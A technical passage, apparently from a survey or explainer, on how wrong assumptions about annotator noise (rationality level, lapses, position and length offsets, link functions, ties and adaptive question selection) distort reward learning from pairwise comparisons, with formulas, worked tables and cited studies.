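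*Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also held the assumed noise level fixed while varying the real one, using a method that estimates a probability distribution from comparisons. Less noisy annotators generally led to better estimates, even though the learner underestimated their β. But annotators whose noise roughly matched the assumed level often led to estimates at least as good as those from nearly noise-free annotators. Noise-free answers reveal the order of the options but not the size of the gaps between them, so a method that needs those sizes can benefit from some noise if it assumes roughly the right amount.

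### Where caution fails

The advice to err low assumes that the learner acts on its best estimate or waits until it is certain. Some systems use Thompson sampling, which draws one reward at random from the posterior and acts on it. After ten answers in the example above, such a system would draw the true reward 57% of the time with β̂ = 0.25, 70% with the correct β̂ = 1, and 78% with β̂ = 4. The overconfident learner does best because most of the answers usually favor the true reward, and the other learners draw the less probable reward more often.

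This may help to explain a result in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). Simulated people chose which type of feedback to give, such as correcting a robot or switching it off, and the experiment varied how rational the learner assumed that choice to be. Assuming a rational choice increased regret when people chose at random, which fits the usual asymmetry. But assuming the correct level of rationality did not always give the lowest regret. The measure of regret averaged over the posterior, as random draws do.

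Caution about an unknown noise level can sometimes call for stronger updates. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) studies a decision maker who does not know a signal's precision and wants to limit worst-case regret. With many observations, the decision maker almost surely infers less than someone who knew the precision. With few, they may infer more, because ignoring the only evidence they have would lead to large regret if it turned out to be good. Robots that ask six or ten questions are closer to the case with few observations.

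A robot with a low β̂ may also wrongly ignore people. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), the robot infers β from a person's behavior and treats a low value as a sign that its features do not explain what the person wants. One suggested response is to dismiss the correction and continue the task. This is reasonable if the person bumped the arm by accident, but not if they pushed it away from a hazard that the robot's features leave out.

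Lowering β̂ for every answer also doesn't correct errors that consistently favour the same kind of answer. Horter and colleagues trained reward models on data in which three out of four labels favoured an answer that reflects a cognitive bias, and then trained language models on those rewards. They tried fixed β̂ values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, and random values. On the larger of their two datasets, the language models gave the correct answer only about 1.7% of the time in every case, compared with 42.4% before this training. The reward models could rescale their rewards, so a lower β̂ left the ranking largely unchanged, with the biased answer still on top. Accuracy rose to 67.6% only when they used another language model to judge each label and lowered β̂ for the labels that looked biased.

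## Assuming the wrong shape of noise: lapses, offsets and link functions

Changing β̂ makes the logistic curve steeper or flatter but leaves its shape the same. Some annotators occasionally answer at random, lean towards one side of the screen or follow a different curve, and no value of β̂ describes them correctly. A learner that assumes the logistic model will still fit the value that best matches their answers. That value depends on the reward gaps in the learner's questions, so the same annotator can look decisive on one set of questions and erratic on another.

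### Formulas for the departures

An annotator with lapse rate λ answers at random in a share λ of the questions and follows the logistic model in the rest:

P(A preferred) = λ/2 + (1 − λ)σ(βΔ)

With λ = 10%, the curve runs from 5% to 95%, so the annotator picks the worse option at least 5% of the time on average, however obvious the choice. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that uses simulated annotators, instead reverses each answer with probability ε. This has the same effect as a lapse rate of 2ε, because a random answer is right half the time.

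An offset b goes inside the logistic function:

P(A preferred) = σ(βΔ + b)

With b = 0.3 and β = 1, the favoured option still wins more than half the time when it is worse by less than 0.3.

A different link function F replaces the logistic curve:

P(A preferred) = F(βΔ)

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews models of this form, in which F is symmetric, so swapping the options turns a probability of 70% into 30%. The oldest is Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the cumulative normal curve, or probit. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show which assumptions about people lead to each link. In both cases, every annotator misjudges the value of each response by some amount and picks the response that seems better. The result is the Bradley–Terry model if the difference between the two errors follows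 a logistic distribution, and Thurstone's if it follows a normal distribution.

Noise can also vary with the options, so that each question z has its own rationality parameter and offset:

P(A preferred) = σ(β_z Δ + b_z)

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposes this model for people with limited attention. A fluent answer with a subtle factual error may be much worse than a sound one, but annotators who miss the error will split almost evenly between the two. A Bradley–Terry learner then treats them as nearly equal in reward.

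The sharpness of answers also varies between people. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The fitted slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. Differences in taste cannot explain this range, because each comparison had a measurable correct answer. The range may be different for preferences about text.

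### Near ties look the same under every link

Any smooth, symmetric link is almost a straight line near zero:

F(βΔ) ≈ ½ + F′(0)βΔ

Here F′(0) is the slope of the curve at zero. Symmetry removes the squared term, so the error in this approximation shrinks with the cube of the gap. The slope is 0.25 for the logistic curve and 0.40 for the probit, so a probit annotator with β = 0.63 answers near ties almost exactly as a logistic annotator with β = 1 does.

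| Reward gap | Logistic, β = 1 | Probit, β = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.98% | 54.99% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.5% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.4% |

At a gap of 0.2, the learner would need about 200 million answers to bring the standard error of the observed rate down to the difference between the curves. At a gap of 4, it would need about 125. Both figures apply only if both values of β are known. If β is free, either curve can exactly match the observed rate at any single gap.

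*Models as Approximations I* (2014), a paper on linear regression, explains that a wrong model is more likely to appear correct over a narrow range of inputs. It also warns that two studies using the same model may reach different estimates simply because their inputs cover different ranges.

Lapses are equally hard to see near zero, where their formula becomes

P(A preferred) ≈ ½ + (1 − λ)βΔ/4

Near a tie, the line relating choice probability to the reward gap is the same for an annotator with lapse rate λ and rationality parameter β as for one who never lapses and has rationality parameter (1 − λ)β. Answers to near ties therefore cannot distinguish someone with β = 1 who lapses in 10% of answers from someone with β = 0.9 who never lapses. A constant offset is easier to see, because it shifts the line away from 50% at a gap of zero. But a learner without an offset in its model will attribute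 that shift to the reward.

### The best-fitting value

Statisticians have long studied the best-fitting value that a wrong model settles on with unlimited data. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values that depends on the model, the values the prior allows and the real distribution of the data. Halbert White studied maximum-likelihood estimates in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982). Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that posteriors over models with infinitely many parameters also concentrate near the best-fitting values.

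If Berk's set contains more than one value, the posterior need not converge. Suppose the true gap between two options is zero, but the learner considers only gaps of +0.5 and −0.5, which are equally wrong. After 10,000 answers, one option will typically lead by about 100 answers, which gives odds of e^50 to 1 in favour of one wrong gap when β̂ = 1. Further answers can reverse the lead and make the learner just as certain of the other wrong gap.

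Usually there is a single best-fitting value, and if every question has the same gap it is easy to calculate. With unlimited data, the learner matches the observed choice rate P exactly, so

β̂ = ln(P / (1 − P)) / Δ

If an annotator with β = 1 lapses 10% of the time on questions with a gap of 4, the choice rate is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.982 = 0.934. The log odds are then 2.65, and dividing by the gap gives β̂ = 0.66. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps and departures. The probit annotator's curve again matches the logistic curve near zero.

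| Gap asked about | 10% lapses | Offset of 0.3 towards the better option | Offset of 0.3 towards the worse option | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.27 |

If the learner instead fixes β̂ at 1 and estimates a feature's weight, the same numbers are the factors by which it scales that weight. A negative value means it learns the opposite of the annotator's preference.

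*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines an estimated quantity as well specified if its value does not depend on where the observations fall. By that standard, the logistic fit is misspecified in every column of the table, although for the probit annotator the problem is barely noticeable until the gaps are large.

Asking about near ties reduces the error from lapses but makes the error from offsets larger relative to the gap. With lapses, a learner that asks only about small gaps underestimates all its weights by about a tenth and keeps their ratios nearly correct. An offset of 0.3 shifts every estimated gap by 0.3, which makes little difference to a gap of 4 but can reverse a gap of 0.2.

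Lapses do more damage when the gap between options varies in size across questions. Suppose two features both deserve a weight of 1, and the options differ by 4 units in questions about the first feature but by 0.2 units in questions about the second. With 10% lapses, the learner estimates the weights at 0.66 and 0.90. It would then give up 1.3 units of the first feature to gain one unit of the second, which lowers the true reward.

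If the learner asks equal numbers of questions with gaps of 0.2 and 4 about a single feature, the large gaps determine almost the whole estimate, because a change in the weight alters the predicted log odds 20 times as much at a gap of 4 as at 0.2. The estimated weight is 0.66 with the lapses and 1.15 with the offset towards the better option. A few easy questions can therefore reduce the error from an offset, but they also introduce error from lapses.

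Errors at large gaps can spread to pairs that nobody compared. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which a model learns that people prefer A to B 99.99% of the time and B to C 2% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that they prefer A to C 99.5% of the time. If the model learns 98.01% for A over B instead, the prediction falls to 50.1%.

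A lapse rate of 4% is enough to cause a large error of this kind. It changes the observed rates to 98.0% for A over B and 3.9% for B over C. From these rates, the formula predicts that the annotator would pick A over C 67% of the time, but the actual rate is 97.5%.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on robot learning, compares two simulated annotators. One follows the Bradley–Terry model and makes most of its mistakes on close comparisons. The other always knows the better option, but the simulation reverses its answers with probability 10% or 15%, regardless of difficulty. The paper notes that no reward function can explain the second annotator's labels. For example, if A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C 98.8% of the time, but this annotator picks A only 90% of the time.

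### Offsets that random order removes

Many annotation systems can remove most of the effect of screen position by randomising which option appears on the left. If annotators lean to the left by b, the offset then favours the better option half the time and the worse option the other half. With β = 1, the average choice rate is

P(A preferred) = ½σ(Δ + b) + ½σ(Δ − b)

This equals ½ when the gap is zero, so neither option gains an advantage. The curve is still slightly too flat, so the offset now acts as a small amount of extra noise. With b = 0.3, the best-fitting β̂ is 0.98 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.99 at a gap of 4. With b = 3, an annotator picks the left of two equal options 95% of the time, and randomising works less well, with β̂ falling to 0.18 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.46 at a gap of 4.

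Averaging the log odds instead of the choice rates removes a constant position offset completely, because the average of Δ + b and Δ − b is Δ. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses this average to score language models. This method requires the learner to estimate the choice rate in each order, which is difficult when annotators see most pairs only once. Alternatively, the learner can estimate one offset for all pairs, much as the sports models in Cattelan's review allow for home advantage.

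A randomised offset has the same mathematical form as the link that Kallus (2025) used in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* to test the effect of assuming the wrong noise model. Kallus simulated preferences from an equal mixture of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions, and trained policies on 1,000 comparisons in each of 1,000 repetitions. One training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which assumes the logistic link and trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

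DPO did well when the shift was zero and got worse as the shift grew. A method that estimated the link function from the data declined only slightly, so the wrong link probably caused most of DPO's decline. But the largest shift was extreme, equivalent to a position offset that would make people pick the left of two equal options 99.8% of the time.

*Sign-SZPO* (2025) describes a similar loss in reinforcement learning experiments. With a mismatched link function, the learned reward no longer matched the true one and the resulting policy got worse. According to the paper, a method called ZPG also lost performance but still learned useful behavior, because it could still identify the better of two policies even though it misjudged the size of the difference.

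Randomising the order does nothing about length or style, because these move with the option. A long answer is still long on the right-hand side of the screen. Xing shows that if each option has its own bonus bᵢ for a familiar format or concise wording, a Bradley–Terry model fits the choices perfectly with the reward

rᵢ = βRᵢ + bᵢ

The fitted reward ranks the pair wrongly whenever the difference in bonuses outweighs the difference in true reward. Asking about other pairs will not reveal the error, because the same fitted rewards match those answers too. The fit is well specified by Buja and colleagues' definition, even though the fitted rewards include the bonuses.

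Where people look may produce an offset of this kind. In the experiment with the rotated bars, each extra second of looking at an item was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as a full step in quality. Xing warns that people may also look longer at an item because they are already inclined to choose it. If eye-catching formatting does attract attention and choices, it will do so whichever side of the screen the text appears on.

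### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when the model is false

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, apply the idea of a best-fitting value directly to reward learning. They prove that training a Bradley–Terry model with the usual loss is equivalent to minimising

average over compared pairs of KL(real choice probability ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′)))

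KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. If some reward function reproduces all the choice probabilities, the fit recovers them for every pair in the data. Otherwise, it finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe when the model can be exact. The choice probabilities must match those in a dataset where, for each prompt, the winning response comes from one distribution and the losing response comes independently from another. Developers can break this condition when they create a preferred response by editing the rejected one, since the two are then closely related.

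Their simulation used 16 items and up to 131,072 comparisons. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry choice probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them, but the best-fitting reward stayed the same. The learned rewards approached that reward with both the original and the altered probabilities. As the data grew, the average error in predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with the original probabilities, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with the altered ones.

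The simulation does not show how far the reward itself can go wrong, because the design kept the target reward fixed.

Sun and colleagues argue that the exact choice probabilities matter less than the ranking, since a reward model that orders responses correctly can select the best one. But an example from Xing shows that a wrong noise model can also reverse the ranking. Three responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. They notice C's faults more easily beside B than beside A, but the majority still prefers the better response in every pair.

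If the data contain each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a reward of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. B ranks first because the annotators prefer it to C by a large majority, but prefer A to C by only a small one. If the same annotators compare A and B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fit gives A 1.09 and B 1.00, which restores the correct order.

Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. Xing removed ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in log odds was cyclic, meaning no single score per model could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

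The misfit was small, at about 0.0013 bits per vote after a rough correction for sampling noise. The evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model (p = 0.06). Limited attention is only one possible cause, because pooling votes from different users and prompts can also produce cycles. A small cyclic share does not mean that the scores are right, because a length or style bonus added to each option's reward produces no cycles.

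## Indifference and forced answers

Annotators often see no difference between two options. If they have to choose anyway, they guess or follow a habit, such as picking the option on the left or the longer text. If the interface allows it, they skip the question or answer "about equal". Cantillo, Amaya and Ortúzar (2010), in *Thresholds and indifference in stated choice surveys*, point out that survey designers aim for options with similar choice probabilities, because easy choices reveal little, and that this often leaves respondents close to indifference. A learner that selects near ties puts its annotators in the same position.

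### Two models of ties

The threshold model assumes that the annotator perceives the reward gap with some error and picks an option only if the perceived gap exceeds δ:

P(A preferred) = σ(β(Δ − δ))

P(B preferred) = σ(β(−Δ − δ))

P(about equal) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

With δ = 0 this is the logistic model. Rao and Kupper proposed the version with a threshold in 1967 for judges whose senses cannot detect small differences, according to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Krishnan (1977), in *Incorporating Thresholds of Indifference in Probabilistic Choice Models*, added a threshold to a logistic model of how commuters in New Jersey travelled to their railway station. This predicted held-out choices significantly better than the ordinary model. *Asking Easy Questions* builds on Krishnan's work for its "About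 Equal" answer, with β = 1 and usually δ = 1.

Davidson published a different model in 1970. The probability of a tie is

P(about equal) = ν / (e^(βΔ/2) + e^(−βΔ/2) + ν)

where ν sets how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, list its properties. The most useful one here is that whenever the annotator does pick an option, the choice follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

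In both models, a tie is evidence about the reward. In the coffee robot example, the gap between movements A and B is +2 under person-first and −1 under laptop-first. With β = δ = 1, the threshold model gives "about equal" a probability of 22% under person-first and 38% under laptop-first. That answer therefore lowers the probability of person-first from 50% to 37%.

### Forced and discarded ties

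Suppose annotators follow the threshold model with β = δ = 1. At a gap of zero, each option wins 27% of the time, and the remaining 46% of answers are ties. At a gap of 4, the better option wins 95.3% of the time, the worse one wins 0.7%, and 4.1% are ties.

If annotators have to choose and split their ties evenly, the better option wins 97.3% of the time at a gap of 4. A logistic learner with β̂ = 1 then infers a gap of 3.58, or 0.90 times the true one. If annotators may declare ties but the learner discards them, the better option wins by 142 to 1 among the remaining answers, and the learner infers a gap of 4.96, or 1.24 times the true one. The table gives these multiples for other gaps, and for Davidson's model with ν set to produce the same 46% of ties at a gap of zero.

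| True gap | Ties (threshold) | Ties forced | Ties discarded | Ties (Davidson) | Ties forced (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% | 0.79 | 1.46 | 46% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.80 | 1.43 | 43% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.84 | 1.37 | 36% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.90 | 1.24 | 19% | 0.53 |

Near a tie, the size of the error depends on t, the share of ties at a gap of zero (here 46%). Under the threshold model, forcing an answer understates the gap by t², or 21%, and discarding ties overstates it by t. Under Davidson's model, forcing an answer understates the gap by t, and discarding ties causes no error. The better treatment therefore depends on which model describes the annotators. Questions with small gaps cannot show which one does, because both models predict almost the same share of ties there. A few questions with large gaps could, since at a gap of 4 the threshold model predicts 4% ties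 and Davidson's predicts 19%.

An error that multiplies every weight by the same factor only rescales the reward, and forcing indifferent people to choose comes close to this under Davidson's model. Under the threshold model, the factor changes with the reward gap between the options, which distorts trade-offs, as lapses do. In the earlier example, two features are equally important, but the gaps are 4 in questions about the first and 0.2 in questions about the second. Forced answers give weights of 0.90 and 0.79, which overvalues the first feature relative to the second. Discarding ties gives 1.24 and 1.46, which undervalues it.

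Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove the general result for forced answers. They assume the threshold model, an even split of ties and unlimited data. With β = 1 and θ = e^δ, the learner infers

Δ̂ = Δ + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))]

The second term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the learner underestimates the strength of every preference, by at most ln((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.43 for δ = 1. Discarding ties instead makes the learner overestimate, by an amount that approaches a higher limit, δ, as the gap grows.

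Simulations in transport research are also evidence against discarding indifferent answers. *If you choose not to decide, you still have made a choice* (Bahamonde-Birke, Navarro and Ortúzar, 2017) generated answers from known parameters and included an indifference option. Modelling the indifferent answers recovered the parameters in most cases, while ignoring them did not.

### Counting a tie as half a win

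A learner can also keep the logistic model and count each tie as half a win for each option. The nineteenth-century psychologist Fechner suggested this for experiments on perception. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) do the same for robot rewards in *Context Matters*, labeling an "equivalent" answer 0.5, halfway between the labels for the two options.

On average, half a win for each option has the same effect as an even split of forced answers, so the multiples in the "Ties forced" columns still apply. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, however, also multiply the contribution of ties by an adjustable weight. Under the threshold model, one value of that weight removes the distortion at every gap:

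weight = 2 / (1 + e^(βδ))

The correction weights each tie by the share of answers that are not ties at a gap of zero, which is 0.54 in the example. At a gap of 4, the 4.1% of answers that are ties count as 2.2%, split equally between the two options. The better option wins by 96.4 to 1.8, or 54.6 to 1 using unrounded percentages, and the natural logarithm of 54.6 is 4, which matches the gap. The correction requires knowing βδ, and it would introduce an error if annotators followed Davidson's model, where the right weight is zero.

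### Habits that look like preferences

Undecided annotators may not split their guesses evenly. Suppose they always pick the longer text. The longer text then wins unless the shorter one seems better by more than δ, which happens with probability

P(longer preferred) = σ(β(Δ + δ))

where Δ is the reward of the longer text minus that of the shorter. This is the formula for an annotator who is never undecided but has an offset of βδ towards length. With β = δ = 1, the longer of two equally good texts wins 73% of the time, and no number of forced answers can show whether the cause is a habit or an offset. As with offsets, a random screen order evens out a habit of picking the left option but not this one.

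García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, describe the same confusion in experiments where people compare two stimuli, such as patterns of different contrast. They simulated 2,000 observers who each gave 880 answers, then fitted the model that had generated the data. When observers could report that they were undecided, the fit recovered their thresholds well. When observers were forced to choose, the threshold estimates were very poor and the other parameter estimates were less accurate.

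### Ties in language model training

Developers of language models commonly discard ties. Chen and colleagues cite the Llama 3 team, which dropped pairs of similar responses before training with DPO. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments on translation and summarization, ordinary DPO did worse when they added closely matched pairs and labelled one response in each as the winner, which supports discarding such pairs for ordinary DPO. When they labelled the pairs as ties and used the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula, performance did not suffer. With either labelling, the added pairs kept the trained model closer to the one it started from. They selected the ties using an automatic quality score or an earlier DPO model, so the experiments do not show how often people would have been indifferent.

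Liu, Ge and Zhu tested a correction for data in which annotators had to choose. The correction inverts their formula during training and requires a value for θ. They tried 2, 5 and 10 on Anthropic's public comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. With a 160-million-parameter model, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 53.3% without the correction to 60.4% with θ = 5. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, two language models acted as judges. Among the cases where each picked a winner, one preferred the corrected version 56% of the time and the other 54%.

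These gains probably do not come from an accurate threshold. A θ of 5 implies that people would call two equally good responses a tie two thirds of the time, and the forced answers contain no direct evidence of that. The paper notes that the correction is also a variant of an existing method that requires a minimum margin between the two responses. That margin could help even if the threshold is inaccurate.

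Liu, Ge and Zhu needed recorded ties for a further experiment, so they had two language models label them. One marked 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties and the other marked 3,553. The advantage of training with the tie model over ordinary DPO grew with the share of tied pairs in the training data. They name the lack of human-labelled ties as the paper's main limitation. Language models may be a poor substitute for human labellers. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged only 4.25% of single-turn questions to be ties and often failed to recognise the ties that people had reported.

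In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, about 160,000 in total, of which 30–40% were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues found that ignoring draws when updating ratings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by a relative 0.5–3%. Draws were about as common between models with distant ratings as between models with close ones, except in the most distant tenth, where they were slightly rarer. Draws were 37% more likely than average on questions that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy.

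These results do not contradict the threshold model, which concerns the gap between two responses. A strong and a weak language model can both answer an easy question correctly, leaving the voter no reason to prefer either response. But the results show that a learner should not treat a tie between two responses as evidence that the language models that produced them are equally good.

### Learning an unknown threshold

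Recorded ties allow the learner to estimate δ. Let L(A) be the log odds of the answer "A" against all other answers, and L(B) the same for "B". The threshold model then gives

βΔ = ½(L(A) − L(B))

βδ = −½(L(A) + L(B))

If annotators answer "A" 50% of the time, "about equal" 38% and "B" 12%, then L(A) is 0 and L(B) is about −2, so βΔ and βδ are both about 1. Forced answers give only one proportion per pair, which is not enough to determine both values. If the formulas give clearly different values of βδ for different pairs, a single threshold does not describe the annotators.

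*Asking Easy Questions* states that learning a separate δ for each user "causes no trouble in practice". The supporting test used 100 simulated users with random rewards and values of δ between 0 and 2. The learner was given only the constraint that δ was not negative, and estimated it together with the reward. It did worse than a learner given the true δ, but better than one that offered no "About Equal" answer. In a separate simulation, using the "About Equal" answers instead of ignoring them improved learning in three tasks and made little difference in the fourth.

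This supports the claim for annotators who follow the formula, with β = 1 and a fixed threshold. It does not cover real people, because the user studies forced a choice in every question. Cantillo and colleagues allow thresholds to vary between people and with the conditions of the choice, and find that omitting thresholds from the model can cause errors in estimation and prediction.

### Indifference, incomparability and disagreement

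Even a precise threshold can make indifference intransitive, which a reward function alone would not do. If δ = 1 and annotators perceive gaps without error, they call rewards of 0 and 0.8 equal, and also 0.8 and 1.6, but prefer 1.6 to 0. A learner that records "about equal" as a gap of exactly zero cannot fit all three answers. *Thresholds and Transitivity in Stochastic Consumer Choice* (1984) takes up this problem in extending Krishnan's model to more than two options.

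Annotators may also answer "about equal" because they cannot compare the options. One robot movement might keep the coffee upright but pass close to a child, while another stays far from the child but risks a spill on the laptop. An annotator with no settled view of this trade-off is not indifferent, but the threshold model treats the answer as a small difference in reward. The learner then infers an exchange rate between the two risks that the annotator never endorsed.

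Improving one option by more than δ can help show whether an annotator is indifferent or cannot compare the options. An indifferent annotator will usually choose the improved option, while one who cannot compare them may remain undecided. In the threshold model, the chance of a tie depends only on the reward gap, but incomparability should become more common as the options differ in more ways. Active learning based on information gain favours pairs with equal predicted rewards and very different features, which are the pairs most likely to be hard to compare.

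Disagreement between annotators can look like indifference too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooled comparisons recover a single score that depends on how the data were sampled and combined, rather than a neutral human preference. Suppose half the annotators have a gap of +3 between A and B and the other half have a gap of −3. With forced answers, each option wins half the time, as it would if every annotator were indifferent.

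Recording ties partly distinguishes the divided group from a truly indifferent one. With β = δ = 1, the divided group declares ties only 10% of the time, compared with 46% for the indifferent group. But a learner that fits one reward and one threshold to the pooled answers still infers a gap of zero, and fits the low tie rate by lowering δ to 0.2. The fitted model then implies that the annotators are sensitive to very small differences and that A and B are equally good, although every annotator strongly prefers one of them. Recording who gave each answer would prevent this mistake, because each annotator's answers consistently favour one option.

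## How adaptive questioning changes the effect of a wrong noise model

When a learner chooses each question from the earlier answers, its data are no longer a random sample. A few mistaken answers can lead it to questions it would otherwise never have asked. This does not bias the posterior if the noise model is right. If it is wrong, adaptive questions can shrink the resulting error or preserve it, depending largely on whether the model is right about which questions leave the annotator undecided.

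### Why the selection rule drops out of the posterior

For a given weight vector w, the probability of a whole session is a product over its questions:

P(session | w) = ∏ Q(question | earlier questions and answers) × P(answer | question, w)

Q is the selection rule and P is the noise model. The rule uses only earlier questions and answers, which the learner has recorded, so Q has the same value for every candidate w and cancels out of Bayes' rule. The learner can therefore update as if the questions were fixed in advance. Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, argued on these grounds that estimation can ignore a survey's adaptive design once the data are collected. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extended the proof to surveys in which people choose between options.

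The proof requires the learner to keep every answer that influenced its questions. Suppose a designer uses a few warm-up answers to choose the later questions and then discards those answers. The later questions still depend on the discarded answers, which depended on w, so Q no longer cancels. Danaf and colleagues show that the estimates can then converge on the wrong values as more people take the survey. In their simulations, this bias shrank as each person made more choices.

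Q cancels even if the noise model is wrong, so the learner still needs no correction for the selection rule. But the rule determines the reward gaps at which the learner applies the wrong formula, and the best-fitting value depends on those gaps.

### The dispute over adaptive surveys

Liu, Otter and Allenby were replying to *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005). Market researchers use conjoint analysis to estimate how much people value each feature of a product. A popular conjoint program selected pairs of products with nearly equal estimated value and asked how strongly people preferred one to the other. Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 respondents who valued ten features at 10, 20 and so on up to 100. After 20 questions, the average estimate was 18% too high for the least valued feature and 12% too high for the most valued.

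Hauser and Toubia attribute this bias to a "winner's curse". The pair that looks closest to a tie often looks that way partly by chance, so its true gap tends to be larger than predicted. They also analyse a version with two features and two questions. The first question measures the difference between the features' values, w₁ − w₂, with random error. The second measures whichever feature now looks less valuable. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, both estimates are too high on average by φ(w₁ − w₂), where φ is the standard normal density. For true values of 2 and 1, the excess is 0.24, which is 12% of the larger value and 24% of the smaller. In the larger simulation, the bias disappeared when they kept the questions but drew new errors for the answers.

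This bias can occur even when the posterior is correct. Hauser and Toubia average over the answers that a person with fixed values might give, whereas the posterior averages over the people who might have given a fixed set of answers. Danaf and colleagues add that Hauser and Toubia left some initial ratings out of the estimation, although the program had used them to choose its questions.

The winner's curse seems to be a minor problem for comparison queries. Hauser and Toubia tested an adaptive method that asks people only which option they prefer, and found no significant difference in bias between it and fixed questions.

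Hauser and Toubia report that in a survey about laptop bags, real respondents' answers contained 16% more error when the program selected near ties than when the questions were fixed. A learner that assumes the same noise for every question would be overconfident about near ties, the questions it asks most. They also fitted a single set of values to simulated respondents with different tastes. Adaptive questions lowered the average estimates by 41% relative to fixed ones, because each respondent's questions moved towards the features that respondent valued least. The fitted model was equally wrong in both cases, but with fixed questions the differences in taste averaged out.

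### A learner that always asks at its estimated tie

The effect of a wrong β̂ is easiest to derive with one unknown. Suppose a robot has to learn how many seconds of delay, θ, a person will accept in exchange for the robot passing one metre farther away. Option A is the wider path, which takes x seconds longer, and option B is the direct path. If each second costs one unit of reward, the gap is θ − x and

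P(A preferred) = σ(β(θ − x))

The known cost of a second fixes the scale, so a wrong β̂ cannot simply rescale θ.

A learner that always asks about the same delay x matches the observed choice rate by estimating the gap θ − x as r(θ − x), where r = β/β̂. If θ is 3, x is 2 and β̂ is four times β, its estimate of θ converges to 2.25, and more answers do not correct the error.

An adaptive learner can vary x. Its uncertainty about the gap is the same for every x, so once the posterior is narrow, information gain is highest at the predicted tie. The learner therefore sets x to its current estimate, θ̂. Near the tie, its updates work as follows:

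1. Under the assumed curve, each answer adds β̂²/4 to the precision of the estimate. After n answers, the stated variance is 4/(nβ̂²).
2. The nth answer moves the estimate up by 2/(nβ̂) if the annotator picks A, and down by the same amount if the annotator picks B.
3. The real annotator picks A with probability ½ + β(θ − θ̂)/4, approximately. The average move is therefore r(θ − θ̂)/n.

This is a Robbins–Monro procedure, a method from 1951 that uses smaller and smaller steps to find the point where a noisy response reaches a target. On average, the nth answer removes a share r/n of the remaining error, so the starting error shrinks roughly as n^(−r).

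The answers also scatter the estimate at random. The kth answer contributes a variance of 4/(k²β̂²), and by the nth answer later steps have multiplied this contribution by (k/n)^(2r). If r exceeds ½, the sum over all answers is approximately

true variance = stated variance × 1/(2r − 1)

If r is below ½, the earliest errors dominate the sum, and the true variance shrinks only as n^(−2r), which is slower than 1/n.

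| Assumed β̂ | r | Starting error left after 100 answers | True variance ÷ stated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true β | 2 | 0.01% | 0.33 |
| Correct | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| One third too high | 0.75 | 3% | 2 |
| Twice the true β | 0.5 | 10% | Grows as ln n |
| Four times the true β | 0.25 | 32% | Grows as √n |

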